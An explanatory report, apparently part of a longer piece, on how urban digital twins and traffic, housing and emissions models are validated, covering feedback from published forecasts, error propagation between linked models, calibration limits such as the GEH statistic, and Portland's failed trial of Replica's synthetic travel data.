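Choosing the model with the lowest error in use doesn't solve this either. Suppose a shop's chance of closing is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, because the forecast scares off lenders. A forecast of 75% is stable, since 75% of the shops then close. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error, even though only 77% of the shops close, because publishing it makes the outcomes more predictable. The numbers are made up, but the effect follows from an example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper. Someone who compares twins only by their error might therefore choose the one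 whose forecasts cause more shops to close.

The National Academies committee warns that two-way interaction between a twin and the real system may create new instabilities. A single validation before launch can't rule these out, because the interaction starts only when people use the twin.

### Holding some decisions back

The most direct way to measure a forecast's effect is to withhold it at random and compare the outcomes. Randomizing by driver doesn't work well for traffic. If half the drivers get new advice and leave a busy road, the other half also benefit from the emptier road, so the two groups may look the same even though everyone gained.

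Google avoided this in a field experiment by switching whole cities between the old and new versions of its Google Maps routing on alternating days. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the experiment, which ran in ten US cities over six months. The new version added a rule that steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road in each city and towards other routes that took about as long. It changed the recommendations for under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35% on all the roads affected, including those that received the diverted cars.

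Those gains are small, but they were measured in real traffic. Earlier, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a conventional traffic simulator to estimate that people who use the app in Salt Lake City save 6.5% of their travel time. The two results are compatible because the simulation estimated how much the app's existing guidance helps its users, while the experiment tested a slight change to that guidance.

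If faster roads lead people to drive more, however, the extra trips will probably fall on both kinds of day, and a day-by-day comparison will miss them. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study, said in an SFGate article quoted in *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (Slashdot, 2026) that such a scheme "cannot be too successful", because more people would start driving and cancel the gain. He said this was why the team had operated only at the margin. A city can therefore learn little from the experiment about what would happen if it rerouted a fifth of its traffic for ten years. Randomly withholding forecasts also raises ethical problems when the forecast is a flood warning, and it is impossible for a single metro line. Even in traffic experiments, people may want to know that they are taking part, and Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed drivers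 or city authorities.

### Keeping a record of the advice

Operators can estimate how people respond to forecasts if they store every forecast, who received it and what those people then did. In the route example, they could find k by measuring how many more drivers switch when the announced gap is a minute larger, then calculate the stable forecast without weeks of trial and error.

But a city can learn the effect of the advice from a log only if the advice varied for reasons unrelated to the traffic. If the app always announces large gaps on busy mornings, nobody can separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a busy morning. The toll that was always zero posed the same problem. Deliberately adding some randomness solves it, for instance by randomly rounding the announced gap up or down each day. A city would also need records from commercial navigation apps, which many of its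 drivers follow and the city doesn't control.

### Simulating the response

Modellers can also build the reaction into the forecast. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) did this for the San Francisco Bay Area with a conventional simulator. The researchers varied the share of drivers who change route in response to congestion in steps of 10% and compared the effects on different kinds of road. Simulating a day with 19 million trips, in which half the vehicles could reroute, took three minutes, so a city could test many assumptions before publishing advice.

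Such a sweep gives a result for each share of drivers, but the experiments and the logs are needed to estimate the real share. If they show only that k lies between 25 and 45, the stable gap in the route example lies between 2.1 and 2.7 minutes, which is precise enough for most purposes. If k is larger, operators can reduce the swings by moving the forecast only part of the way towards each observation. With k at 50, the announced gap kept swinging between 4 and 0 minutes, but if operators move it halfway towards the observed gap, it goes from 4 to 2 minutes and stays there.

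Partial correction works here because the drivers' response counteracts the forecast. In a loop like PredPol's, where the response reinforces the prediction, partial correction would only delay the outcome. For the slowest loops, even a good estimate of this year's response isn't enough, because the people who will fill a new road may not have moved to the city yet.

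## How do errors spread when models of different subsystems are joined?

A traffic model can't forecast who will live beside a new road in twenty years, so a digital twin has to take that forecast from a housing model. The traffic model's results then go into an emissions model, whose results go into a model of the air. As the National Academies committee points out, a quantity that one model calculates may be a parameter in the next. Any error in that quantity also passes into the next model, and it can grow as it moves from model to model.

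### One chain

In a constructed example, a housing model forecasts 10% too many households for a new district, and every other model in the chain is exactly right. All the traffic on the road into town comes from this district, so the traffic model puts 10% too many cars on it. To turn cars into minutes, many traffic models use a curve that the US Bureau of Public Roads developed:

travel time = empty-road time × (1 + 0.15 × (volume / capacity)⁴)

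The delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. If the true traffic equals the road's capacity, a trip that takes 20 minutes on an empty road has 3 minutes of delay. If the model predicts 10% too many cars, the predicted delay is 1.1⁴, or 1.46, times as long, which makes 4.4 minutes. A 10% error in households has become a 46% error in delay. The whole trip comes out only 6% too long, which hardly matters for a bus timetable. But if the council values a wider road by the delay it would remove, it may overstate the benefit by nearly half.

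The extra cars also raise the road's emissions, and the pollution it adds to the air nearby, by at least 10%. The last model estimates exposure by multiplying that pollution by the number of people who breathe it, which is also 10% too high, so its estimate is at least 21% too high. The error counts twice because the non-existent households add to both the traffic and the number of people exposed.

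A steep delay curve causes errors even when the traffic forecast is right on average. Suppose traffic is equally likely to be 20% below capacity or 20% above it. The delay is then either 0.41 or 2.07 times the delay at capacity, which averages 1.24. A modeller who passes only the average traffic to the next model will underestimate the expected delay by about a fifth.

Testing the models separately wouldn't reveal any of this. Modellers typically validate a traffic model using observed trips as input, and an air-quality model using measured emissions. Each test shows how much error a model adds, but not how much will come from the model before it. Joining models can also expose errors that calibration had hidden. In the earlier bridge model, a trip table that was 10% too large cancelled another error. Replacing that table with an accurate one would make the model forecast 9% too few cars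 on the bridge, so a better input would produce a worse forecast.

### When the chain is a loop

Households choose where to live partly by travel time, so the traffic model's results also go back to the housing model. Suppose that this loop returns a share g of every change. An error e then comes back as a further error of ge, which comes back as g²e, and so on. The total is

e + ge + g²e + … = e / (1 − g)

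At g = 0.5, an error of 10% grows to 20%, and at g = 0.8 it grows to 50%. If g is 1 or more, the error never settles. When g is close to 1, a small mistake in estimating it has a large effect, since a rise from 0.8 to 0.85 takes the final error from 50% to 67%. g can also be negative, for example if congestion puts people off moving to the district, and at −0.5 the 10% error shrinks to about 7%.

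Neither model contains g, because g is the product of housing's response to travel time and travel time's response to housing. A model can match today's counts and still have the wrong response, as models A and B in the toll example showed.

### How much spread a travel model adds

Zhao and Kockelman (2002), in *The propagation of uncertainty through travel demand models*, measured how uncertainty spreads through a conventional four-step travel model. The model covered only car trips to work in the morning peak, on a network of 25 zones and 818 road links around Irving, Texas. They ran it 100 times, each time drawing new values for the number of households and jobs in every zone and for all the model's parameters, with a standard deviation of 30% of the average.

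The average spread grew through the first three steps. The fourth step, which assigns cars to roads, reduced it, but generally not below the 30% spread in the inputs. The reduction probably happened because traffic on a road is the sum of many flows between pairs of zones, and independent errors in a sum partly cancel. For the same reason, total distance driven had a spread of only 24%. The cancelling was limited because the errors were not fully independent. In a run with more jobs than average, most roads were busier at once.

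The spread in travel time differed far more between two roads than the spread in traffic. On one road, loaded to about 110% of capacity, the spread was 31% for traffic and 190% for travel time. On the other, at about a quarter of capacity, it was 32% for traffic and 13% for travel time. Zhao and Kockelman used a steeper version of the congestion curve, with a coefficient of 0.84 instead of 0.15 and a power of 5.5. With this curve, overestimating traffic by 10% on a road at capacity makes the delay 69% too long.

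The researchers assumed the 30% figure and didn't compare the results with real traffic, so the study measures how a travel model passes on uncertainty, not how wrong its forecasts are. It also didn't feed travel times back into the earlier steps.

Rodier and Johnston (2002), in *Uncertain socioeconomic projections used in travel demand and emissions models*, traced forecast errors through to emissions, using models of the Sacramento region in California. Plausible errors in forecasts of household income and fuel prices made little difference, but errors in population and job forecasts mattered more. According to Zhao and Kockelman, these errors could make a region's transport plan fail its air-quality test within five or ten years.

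### Bayesian melding

A city that wants to know how far its forecasts may be off needs something better than an assumed 30%. One option is Bayesian melding, which measures the model's past errors and carries them forward. *Assessing uncertainty in urban simulations using Bayesian melding* (Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell, 2007) applied it to UrbanSim, a conventional agent-based simulator in which households, firms and developers choose locations year by year.

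The modellers start by drawing many sets of plausible inputs and running the simulator with each, from a past year up to a year for which they have data. They compare each run with the data to estimate its typical error, and give it a weight w proportional to how probable the data would be if that run were right:

wᵢ ∝ P(data | run i)

Then they continue the runs into the future. They place a bell curve as wide as the errors they measured around each run's forecast, and add up the curves according to the weights. This gives a range of outcomes with probabilities.

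The simulation of the Eugene-Springfield area of Oregon started in 1980. The researchers measured its errors in 1994 and checked the forecasts against the number of households in each of 295 zones in 2000. They compared melding with the simpler practice of rerunning the model with the same inputs and different random numbers. The reruns gave ranges that were too narrow, while the melding ranges contained the true counts about as often as they should. Most of the uncertainty came from errors in the model itself, which all the reruns share, and little came from variation in the inputs and random numbers.

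The planning agency for the Seattle region has since used the method to add such ranges to its published forecast for 2040 (Ševčíková, Simonson and Jensen, 2015, *Assessing and integrating uncertainty into land-use forecasting*). If the model forecasts 10,000 households in a district in that year, the agency's error estimates imply a 95% range of about 8,100 to 12,100. For 10,000 jobs, the range is about 6,300 to 14,600.

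Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The agency used data for 2006, 2008 and 2010 to estimate how fast errors grow, then extended that growth over thirty years. It also took the region's total households and jobs from an economic forecast and held them fixed. But in Zhao and Kockelman's study, total jobs were among the inputs most strongly linked to traffic. A travel model that used these ranges would therefore leave out one of its main sources of uncertainty.

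### A housing model joined to a travel model

*Uncertain benefits* (Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell, 2011) extended melding to a joined pair of models, connecting UrbanSim to the Seattle region's travel model to forecast commute times in 2020 with and without the Alaskan Way Viaduct, an elevated highway along the waterfront. For 14 commutes measured in 2005, the joined models gave about twice the observed time. This comparison alone can't show how much of the error came from the travel model and how much from the households and jobs that UrbanSim supplied. The researchers corrected the error by roughly halving every simulated time and treating the remaining scatter as uncertainty, which assumes that the same correction will work in 2020 on a network without the viaduct.

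For the eight trips that used the viaduct, removing it was typically forecast to add about 6 minutes, but all eight 95% ranges included zero. The joined models were too uncertain to show whether removal would lengthen these trips, so the ranges aren't evidence that it would be harmless. The state's transport department had published single figures of 10 to 13 minutes for three of the trips. Sevcikova and Nichols, in *Land use uncertainty in transportation forecast*, later joined UrbanSim to an agent-based travel model of the same region. They found that planners who compared scenarios by single numbers would in many cases have reached very different conclusions.

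In the viaduct study, UrbanSim moved forward a year at a time, but the travel model needed about 16 hours for each simulated year, so the researchers ran it only once every five simulated years. Between those runs, the simulated households chose homes using old travel times. This makes errors build up more slowly in any loop between the models. With g at 0.8 and a starting error of 10%, the error would be 18% after the first travel run and 34% after the fourth, and would eventually approach 50%. A five-year backcast, which starts a model in a past year to predict known results, would therefore make the joined models look much better than they are.

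Differences in spatial scale can cause errors even if both models are right. In a constructed example, an air-quality model correctly gives a zone an average of 40 units of pollution, with 60 in the half nearest a main road and 20 in the other half. A housing model correctly gives the zone 1,000 residents. Multiplying the two gives the right total exposure if people live evenly across the zone, but if only 100 of them live in the half near the road, the average exposure of all 1,000 is 24, and the joined models overstate it by two thirds. Scales also differed in the Seattle models, where UrbanSim worked with more than a million parcels of land but the travel model had only 938 zones and no traffic signals. The researchers warned that the travel model might understate delays on downtown streets.

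### Which input causes the uncertainty?

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up a model's uncertainty among its inputs. An input's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's true value:

S = variance of the average output for each value of the input / total variance of the output

In a constructed example, the road into town has a forecast delay of 3 minutes at capacity. The number of households may turn out 5% lower or higher than forecast, and the number of trips per household 10% lower or higher, with all four combinations equally likely. The standard congestion curve gives these delays:

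| | Trips per household 10% low | Trips per household 10% high |
|---|---|---|
| Households 5% low | 1.6 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Households 5% high | 2.4 minutes | 5.3 minutes |

The forecast averages either 2.0 or 4.5 minutes depending on the trip rate, and the difference between those averages accounts for 76% of the variance. The number of households accounts for 21%. The remaining 3% comes from an interaction, because an error in one input changes the forecast more when the other input is high. An input's total index includes its interactions, so the totals are 79% for the trip rate and 24% for the number of households. The city should therefore pay for a travel survey before it pays for a better housing forecast.

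Zhao and Kockelman instead used correlations and regression, which need fewer runs but can miss an input whose effect rises and then falls. Sobol indices also have weaknesses. They depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, their shares add up to the total variance only if the inputs vary independently, and they give no share to a cause that the modellers left out.

They also take a lot of computing time. A common method needs N × (k + 2) runs for k inputs, where N is often around 1,000. Zhao and Kockelman's model had 117 uncertain inputs, which would mean 119,000 runs. At 16 hours a run, as in Seattle, one computer would need more than 200 years.

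### Surrogates

Simulators can take a long time to run, which is a major reason to use surrogate models. To train one, researchers decide which inputs to vary and how far, run the simulator many times, and fit a neural network to the results. They usually hold out some runs to check the network's accuracy and to decide when to stop training.

The choice of training runs limits what the network can learn. *MEmilio* (2026), which presents software for simulating epidemics, includes a graph neural network trained on 1,000 simulator runs that differed in how many people were infected at the start and where. These runs are useful for predicting what happens if an outbreak begins in another town, but they include no policy that changes how often people meet. Likewise, the traffic surrogate for Eastern Massachusetts was trained on examples relevant to a new road closure but not to a toll.

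The bridge example from the first section shows how a surrogate can pass its tests and still miss the answer. Suppose that modellers train one on simulator runs that narrow the bridge by anything up to half. All 800 vehicles still travel, and the simulator gives these results:

| Bridge capacity left | Bridge | Ring road | Residential street | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | 200 | 0 | 9.0 |
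| 75% | 514 | 286 | 0 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 400 | 400 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0% (outside the training runs) | 0 | 720 | 80 | 11.6 |

The residential street is empty in every training run, so a network that always predicts zero traffic there will be perfect for that street on any runs the modellers hold back. Suppose the network has also learned the exact formula that links travel time to capacity in those runs. For a full closure, the formula gives 12 minutes, which is only 3% too long. But the network puts all 800 vehicles on the ring road, while the simulator puts 80 on the residential street. A good score for travel time is therefore weak evidence that the network correctly predicts traffic on the residential street, which is what the residents care about.

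One way round this is to train a surrogate model to imitate individuals instead of totals. *Learning Individual Behavior in Agent-Based Models with Graph Diffusion Networks* (2025) trains a network to reproduce how each simulated agent changes from one step to the next. The researchers tested it on a model of predators and prey and on Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move if too few of their neighbours are like them. The surrogate reproduced the behaviour of the whole system beyond the period it was trained on. That is encouraging, but predicting a later period under the same rules is easier than predicting the effects of a new policy. The method also requires data on exactly who interacts with whom, which nobody has for a real city.

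Planners can use a surrogate to search hundreds of options, then run the full simulator on the few they like best. In the example, one simulator run with the bridge closed would have revealed the 80 vehicles. The simulator's own errors remain, so a surrogate that stays within 2% of a simulator that is 20% wrong can be 22% wrong about the city, although its developers normally report the 2%.

### Rival models side by side

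If it is unclear which model is right, a city can run several and see where they differ. A council that saw the toll forecasts from models A and B side by side would know not to rely on either without a trial.

Most city twins make it difficult to compare models because one organisation chooses the models and builds the links between them. *The Urban Model Platform* (Herzog, Degkwitz and Verma, 2025) describes an alternative that Hamburg has run since early 2025. Departments, universities and others can host their own models, and the platform gives access to all of them through open standards. It lets models exchange results and allows several models of the same subsystem. One official wanted the city to own a noise model that it could keep developing, instead of paying consultants for a new report each time. Another wanted the city to state what each algorithm is and is not suitable for.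 The city had only just started adding its models when the paper was written, so there was little evidence yet on whether the comparisons lead to better decisions.

Agreement between rival models is weaker evidence if they share inputs. Three traffic models that all use the housing forecast with 10% too many households will probably all overstate the delay, and their agreement may make the council more confident in a wrong estimate. To find such an error, the city also has to vary the housing forecast, which multiplies the number of runs. Three housing models, three traffic models and two air-quality models make 18 chains to run for every policy.

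## How is a model checked against counts and meters, and what counts as passing?

Before a city runs any of those chains, modellers adjust each model until it roughly reproduces a set of measurements, mostly traffic counts and energy bills, and then compare the remaining error with a limit. Engineers wrote the best-known limits for conventional simulators of traffic or single buildings, but similar limits now appear in reports on partly learned models.

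### Calibrating a traffic model

The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* (2026) sets out the steps for a conventional traffic model. Modellers first enter the road network's lanes, lengths, banned turns and signal timings. They should find mistakes at this stage, because later adjustments can hide them. One simple check is whether each road in the model is 1.1 to 1.3 times as long as the straight line between its ends.

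They also have to check that the program has solved its equations. The usual measure is the extra cost of the drivers' chosen routes over the cheapest routes, as a percentage of the cheapest cost. The department's guideline is 0.1% or less. In the bridge example from the first section, the measure would be 8.8% if the program stopped early with 760 vehicles on the ring road and 40 on the residential street.

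Next, modellers adjust speeds and junction capacities until journey times look right, and inspect the routes the model assigns to a sample of trips. Observations of real routes are rarely available, so modellers have to judge the modelled routes by local knowledge, which the department doesn't regard as true validation.

Modellers next check the table of trips between districts, which they estimate from surveys or phone data. They assign the trips to roads and compare the resulting traffic with counts along screenlines. A screenline is a line across the map with a counter on every road that crosses it. If the totals disagree, the modellers can rebuild the table or use matrix estimation, which raises and lowers the table's entries until the model's traffic fits the counts.

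After final adjustments, for instance to signal timings, the department suggests increasing trips by 10% or 20% to see whether queues form where they should. The last step is validation, which the department asks modellers to do with data not used in the earlier steps. Any change modellers make to reduce the differences between the model and the data counts as calibration.

### Why a good fit proves little

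Matrix estimation can make a wrong model match the counts. In a constructed example, 1,000 vehicles an hour travel into the centre, 600 over a bridge and 400 by a ring road. Only the bridge has a counter. A modeller has entered too low a speed for the bridge, so the model sends only half the vehicles over it, 500 against a count of 600. Matrix estimation raises the number of trips to 1,200 so that the bridge matches its count, but this also puts 600 vehicles on the ring road instead of 400. If the council then tests a bridge closure, the model will send 1,200 vehicles to the ring road, though only 1,000 exist.

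Very different trip tables can match the same counts equally well, a problem called equifinality. This is hard to avoid because a model with 300 districts has 90,000 entries in its trip table, while a city may have only a few hundred counters.

The Department for Transport therefore limits how much matrix estimation may change. Average trip lengths and the flows between large areas should stay within 5% of their original values. If a model can meet the validation limits only with larger changes, the modellers should keep the changes small and report a poorer fit. In the example, a 20% increase in trips would break this rule. A screenline across both roads would also have revealed the problem, because the model had 1,200 vehicles and the count was 1,000.

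These safeguards need enough counts for modellers to keep some back. The department accepts that there often aren't enough, and allows modellers to test a model against counts and later calibrate it with the same ones, if they explain how much the model changed in between. Others acknowledge the limitation. Metro's *Kate Validation Report* (2017), from the regional government of Portland, Oregon, compares its conventional travel model with a household survey and says that this "doesn't constitute model validation". This is probably because Metro also used the survey to build the model.

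### The GEH statistic

A percentage error is a poor guide to traffic counts, because a few extra cars can double the flow on a quiet street. Many traffic engineers use the GEH statistic instead, named after the initials of its inventor, Geoffrey E. Havers:

GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

The GEH statistic compares the hourly traffic flow in the model with the counted flow. If the model has 1,200 vehicles against a count of 1,000, GEH is 6.0, which fails the usual limit of 5. If it has 120 against 100, GEH is 1.9 and the road passes, although the error is 20% in both cases.

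The formula divides the error by the square root of the average of M and C, which allows for chance variation in counts. If cars arrived independently, an hourly count that averages 100 would typically vary by about 10, or 10%, and one that averages 1,000 by about 32, or 3%. With a limit of 5, a model can overstate a count of 100 by 57%, a count of 1,000 by 16% and a count of 5,000 by 7%. The limit only makes sense for hourly flows. A model with 12,000 vehicles a day against a count of 10,000 is again 20% too high, but its GEH is 19.

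These are the UK limits:

| Comparison | Limit | Share of cases that should meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Total traffic across a screenline | Within 5% | About 95% |
| Roads with under 700 vehicles an hour | Within 100 vehicles | Over 85% |
| Roads with 700 to 2,700 vehicles an hour | Within 15% | Over 85% |
| Roads with over 2,700 vehicles an hour | Within 400 vehicles | Over 85% |
| GEH on any road | Under 5 | Over 85% |
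| Journey time along a route | Within 15%, or 1 minute if that is more | Over 85% |

A road passes if it meets either the limit for its size or the GEH limit. This is lenient on quiet streets. In the last section, a surrogate model predicted no traffic on the residential street when the bridge closed, while the simulator predicted 80 vehicles an hour. That error is within the limit of 100 vehicles an hour for a street that size, so the surrogate would pass there even though its GEH is 12.6.

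The 85% rule also allows a model of a city with 200 counted roads to pass when its figures for nearly 30 of them are wrong by any amount, and those roads could all be near the bridge. The department asks modellers to examine such outliers and to pay most attention to the roads around the scheme they are assessing.

### Energy meters

For building-energy models, the usual reference is Guideline 14 from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. It uses two measures. Mean bias error is the total error as a percentage of the total energy measured, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. CV(RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, divided by the average measured use, so errors can't cancel.

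The 2002 edition describes a model as typically calibrated if its bias is within 10% and its CV(RMSE) within 30% on hourly data, or within 5% and 15% on monthly data. Sheffer (2017), a green-building certification specialist, noted on a professional forum that project teams often use these limits when planning how to measure a building's performance.

In a hypothetical example, an office uses 60 kilowatt-hours in each of the 12 night hours and 140 in each of the 12 day hours, and a model predicts 100 for every hour. The model matches the monthly bills exactly, so its error is zero on both measures. Its bias is still zero against hourly readings, but its CV(RMSE) is 40%, so it fails. The monthly test would be good enough for estimating the annual energy bill, but it would mislead someone deciding whether the local power cable can carry the afternoon load.

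Some evidence suggests that a good fit to meters is a better sign that a model is right than a good fit to traffic counts. *Suitability of ASHRAE guideline 14 metrics for calibration* describes tests that compare how closely calibrated models match a building's energy use with how closely they recover each variable in its true description. The results supported the two ASHRAE measures, although the researchers also suggested alternatives. However, a building is simpler than a city, and if a city twin's estimate for one type of building is 10% too high, adding more buildings of that type won't reduce the percentage error.

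### Where the limits come from

The limits are mostly rules of thumb. The Department for Transport says experience has shown that its limits produce models robust enough for appraising major road schemes. Australia's national transport guidance, ATAP, suggests tolerances of about 20% on individual roads and 10% on screenlines. A model that puts 8% too many vehicles across a screenline would be acceptable in Australia but not in Britain.

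The department also warns that meeting or missing its limits doesn't show whether a model is fit for purpose, and it tells modellers not to cite the limits as proof of fitness in their reports. It considers a model fit if the output supports robust conclusions. For a particular scheme, it recommends varying the model's weaker parts to see whether the conclusion about the scheme changes. This is better than any fixed percentage because it shows whether the model's weaknesses affect the decision, but it is also more work, which probably explains why fixed percentages remain popular.

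### An acceptance test in Northern California

Replica, which began inside Alphabet's city-building business, Sidewalk Labs, sells simulated data on how people travel. Its *Seasonal Mobility Model Methodology Extended (Places)* describes the current version. The company trains models of individual behaviour on phone location data and assigns one to each adult in a synthetic population. It then runs a conventional simulation of a typical day, in which drivers change their route or departure time as congestion builds, and adjusts the result to fit traffic and transit counts.

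Replica's *Data quality report* (2021) for Northern California compares a typical Saturday in autumn 2019 with observations and sets a limit for most categories. A second Replica *Data quality report* (2021), for a typical Thursday that season, uses the same limits.

| Category | Limit | Saturday error | Thursday error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads with under 10,000 vehicles a day | 50% | 42% | 56% |
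| Roads with 40,000 to 60,000 vehicles a day | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| Roads with over 100,000 vehicles a day | 10% | 11% | 7% |
| Transit lines with over 20,000 boardings a day | 15% | 27% | 3% |
| All transit boardings | 5% | 9% | 2% |
| Taxi and ride-hailing trips, by hour | 25% | 29% | 29% |
| Total freight traffic | 25% | 0.05% | 0.14% |

On Saturday the quiet roads passed, and Replica marked the busiest roads as approximately meeting the limit, although they missed it by a point. The largest transit lines clearly failed. On Thursday the largest transit lines passed easily, while the quiet roads failed. A city that saw only one of these reports might misjudge what it could use the data for.

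The limits are looser for quieter roads, so they seem to reflect how hard traffic is to predict on each kind of road rather than how accurate a planner needs the figure to be. An error of 42% on a back street passes, but it could easily be larger than the effect of a new bus lane or school. The freight result is suspicious because the total is off by only 0.05%, while errors in car traffic range from 5% to 56%. Replica probably fitted the freight total to the counts.

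The reports list limits for traffic speeds but no errors. They list neither for walking and cycling, even though the Saturday simulation contains about 13 million walking trips and 1 million bicycle trips, together 22% of all trips.

Replica now calibrates its model to all the counts available for a region and season, then reports how well the model fits those same counts. If the company did the same in 2021, the errors in the table come from calibration data, and the reports aren't validation by the UK definition. The company also discards counts from sensors it judges faulty, and gives the example of one that recorded far less traffic than the model predicted and varied widely from day to day. Discarding erratic sensors is sensible, but if staff look for faults mainly where the model and the sensor disagree, they will keep faulty sensors that happen to agree with the model, and the reported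 error will be too low.

An independent test gives a better idea of the accuracy. Heidger, Nelson and Willett (2025), in *Uncertainty in Cell-Phone Generated Bike and Pedestrian Volumes*, compared Replica's figures with video counts at 33 sites in Santa Barbara, California. R², the share of the variation in video counts between sites that a straight-line fit to the model's figures explains, was 0.92 for cars, 0.23 for bicycles and 0.05 for pedestrians. At the worst pedestrian site, the model's figure was nearly eight times the video count. Replica leaves out recreational trips such as jogging, which would explain some underestimates, but it overestimated pedestrians at about half the sites.

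Even the result for cars should be read with some care, because R² ignores consistent errors. A model that halved every count would still have an R² of 1. In Santa Barbara, the model's counts were too low at most sites, particularly the quieter ones.

### What averages hide

A model can match total traffic closely and still have large errors at individual locations. *Model Validation*, by Triangle Modeling and Analytics, compares a conventional travel model of the region around Raleigh and Durham, North Carolina, with counts at 4,193 locations. The model's total traffic is only 1.5% below the total count, but its typical error at a location, calculated in the same way as CV(RMSE), is 35%. That error is 57% on roads with up to 10,000 vehicles a day and 8% on roads with more than 100,000.

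The overall error of 35% is an average, so it depends on which roads the region counts. The Triangle has many counters on small streets, where errors are large. If it had counted only the 582 roads with more than 25,000 vehicles a day, the same model would have scored about 17%. A city can therefore improve its score by counting fewer small streets. The Triangle's modellers point out that errors for each size of road are more informative. Those errors still don't show how the model responds to a change.

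Averaging over days hides unusual days. Replica simulates a typical Thursday, so its data can't show what happens on a Thursday with a football match or a flood. To protect privacy, its current method also drops any daily pattern of activities unless at least 20 similar ones appear in the data. Replica acknowledges that this lowers the number of trips and, in its 2021 reports, that it makes hourly traffic less accurate at night. Someone who cleans offices at 3 a.m. and then takes a child to school across town may be missing from the simulation, even though night-bus planners would particularly want to know about them.

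### Portland's test of Replica

In December 2018, Portland's city council unanimously approved a trial of Replica. Templeton (2018), in *SimCity In Stumptown*, reported that the city, the transit agency TriMet and Metro would pay $457,300 for a year and get a simulation of the region with 2.3 million synthetic people. Their existing data were patchy. Metro's latest travel survey dated from 2011 and covered 6,450 households. The city had bicycle sensors on two bridges, and volunteers counted pedestrians by hand.

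Metro's *Replica pilot summary* (2020) lists three benefits the agency hoped for: better coverage of walking, cycling and ride-hailing than other sources gave, data on travellers' income, age and race, and updates every three months. The updates would let planners see whether people used a new trail, or which routes mattered most to people on low incomes.

Under Metro's rules from January 2020 (Metro, 2020), staff would repeatedly test samples of the data against criteria in the contract. Nobody could use the data for planning until Metro, TriMet and the city agreed in writing that the data met the criteria. Metro would start paying for access only if the data passed, and the project would end if they failed. Metro expected to finish the tests in about April 2020.

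By August, Metro had decided that Replica had failed. Replica then proposed changing the criteria, according to BikePortland's *Metro terminates ‘smart city’ data project meant to help count bikes*, which draws on Kate Kaye's reporting for Red Tail Media. Eliot Rose, who worked on the project at Metro, replied that under the proposal Metro couldn't rely on Replica for data on cycling and walking, as an input to its travel model, or for detailed equity analyses. Metro had wanted the partnership for these uses.

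Replica's representative reasonably objected that the agencies had supplied too little data to test against, with only seven bicycle sensors and pedestrian counts that covered two hours a day at each location. Turning a two-hour count into a daily figure requires an assumption about the rest of the day. If volunteers count 300 people in two hours, the daily total is 2,000 if those hours have 15% of the day's walkers and 1,200 if they have 25%. The Department for Transport wants at least two weeks of automatic counts before modellers use a vehicle count in matrix estimation. With data this limited, a test may fail because of errors in the model or in the counts.

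But the shortage of counts is a reason to be unsure about the model, not to accept it. Metro wanted Replica because it lacked good data on walking and cycling, and the same lack made Replica's data hard to check. A city in this position could pay for a few dozen continuous counters before it buys a model, since the counters would be useful even if the model failed.

Replica and Metro gave different reasons for the end of the project. In statements to the BBC that appear in National Technology News' *Google ditches Portland smart city project*, Replica said that its refusal to compromise on privacy had frustrated Metro and led to an early end. Metro said that it had ended the relationship after reviewing draft data and had paid Replica nothing. According to a summary by Govlaunch, Metro had asked for the raw data that Replica used to create its synthetic people, and Replica thought that handing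 the data over would violate users' privacy.

Both accounts could be true. When an agency has few counts, one of the only other ways to check synthetic trips is to compare them with the raw ones, which a company that has promised privacy can't easily allow. But privacy doesn't explain the failed criteria, and the later results from Santa Barbara suggest that Metro's doubts about the cycling and walking data were justified. The agencies could easily act on those doubts because they had set the criteria and the right to leave in advance.

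### Correcting a model while it runs

Calibration normally ends before anyone uses the model, but a digital twin can keep adjusting to live data through data assimilation. One method, the particle filter, runs many copies of a model at once. Each copy, or particle, starts from a slightly different guess about the current state of the city.

In a constructed example, four copies of a traffic model forecast that 500, 600, 700 and 800 vehicles will cross the bridge in the next hour, an average of 650. The counter then records 720, and its readings are typically off by about 50. The filter gives each copy a weight that depends on how probable the reading would be if that copy were right:

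wᵢ ∝ exp(−(count − forecastᵢ)² / (2 × 50²))

The weights are almost zero for the first copy, 4% for the second, 73% for the third and 22% for the fourth. The weighted average is 718, so one reading has moved the estimate most of the way to the count. The filter then draws four new copies according to the weights, probably three of the third copy and one of the fourth. It adds small random changes so that identical copies can diverge, then runs them all forward to the next reading.

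Bayesian melding weights its runs in much the same way, but a particle filter reweights them with every new reading. That takes a lot of computing. Running 1,000 copies of the Seattle travel model would occupy one computer for nearly two years. A large city also needs far more copies than a single bridge does. If one copy in ten is close to the truth on any given street, and the streets vary independently, only one in a million is close on six streets at once. Real streets are related, which helps, but a filter for a whole city still needs a fast model or some way to treat districts separately.

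Some city twins have started to use live data in a similar way. *Digital twin for urban car traffic emission* (Jostmann, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines traffic cameras with simulation in Kista, a district of Stockholm, to estimate current emissions and forecast future ones. The cameras can also help estimate the trip table. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and a first step towards a fully validated system, so it isn't yet evidence that live correction improves a city's forecasts.

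A model that receives constant corrections can look accurate now and still predict badly, because there are no counts yet to correct its forecasts. Suppose that traffic on a road is 1,000 vehicles an hour at 6:00 and rises by 100 every quarter of an hour until 9:30. The twin's model wrongly assumes that traffic stays constant. Each quarter of an hour, a counter gives the exact flow and the twin moves its estimate 80% of the way to it. At 8:30 the true flow is 2,000 and the twin shows 1,975, which is 1% too low (GEH 0.6). But its forecast for 9:30 is also 1,975, which is 18% below the true flow of 2,400 (GEH 9.1).

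The corrections can reveal the problem. In this example the twin has to add about 100 vehicles every time, whereas corrections to a sound model would go down as often as up and average about zero. Operators should therefore store the corrections as well as the corrected estimates. They should also score each forecast as it stood before new data arrived, at the lead time required for the decision. If officials need an hour to open an extra lane, the relevant error is the one-hour error, 18%.

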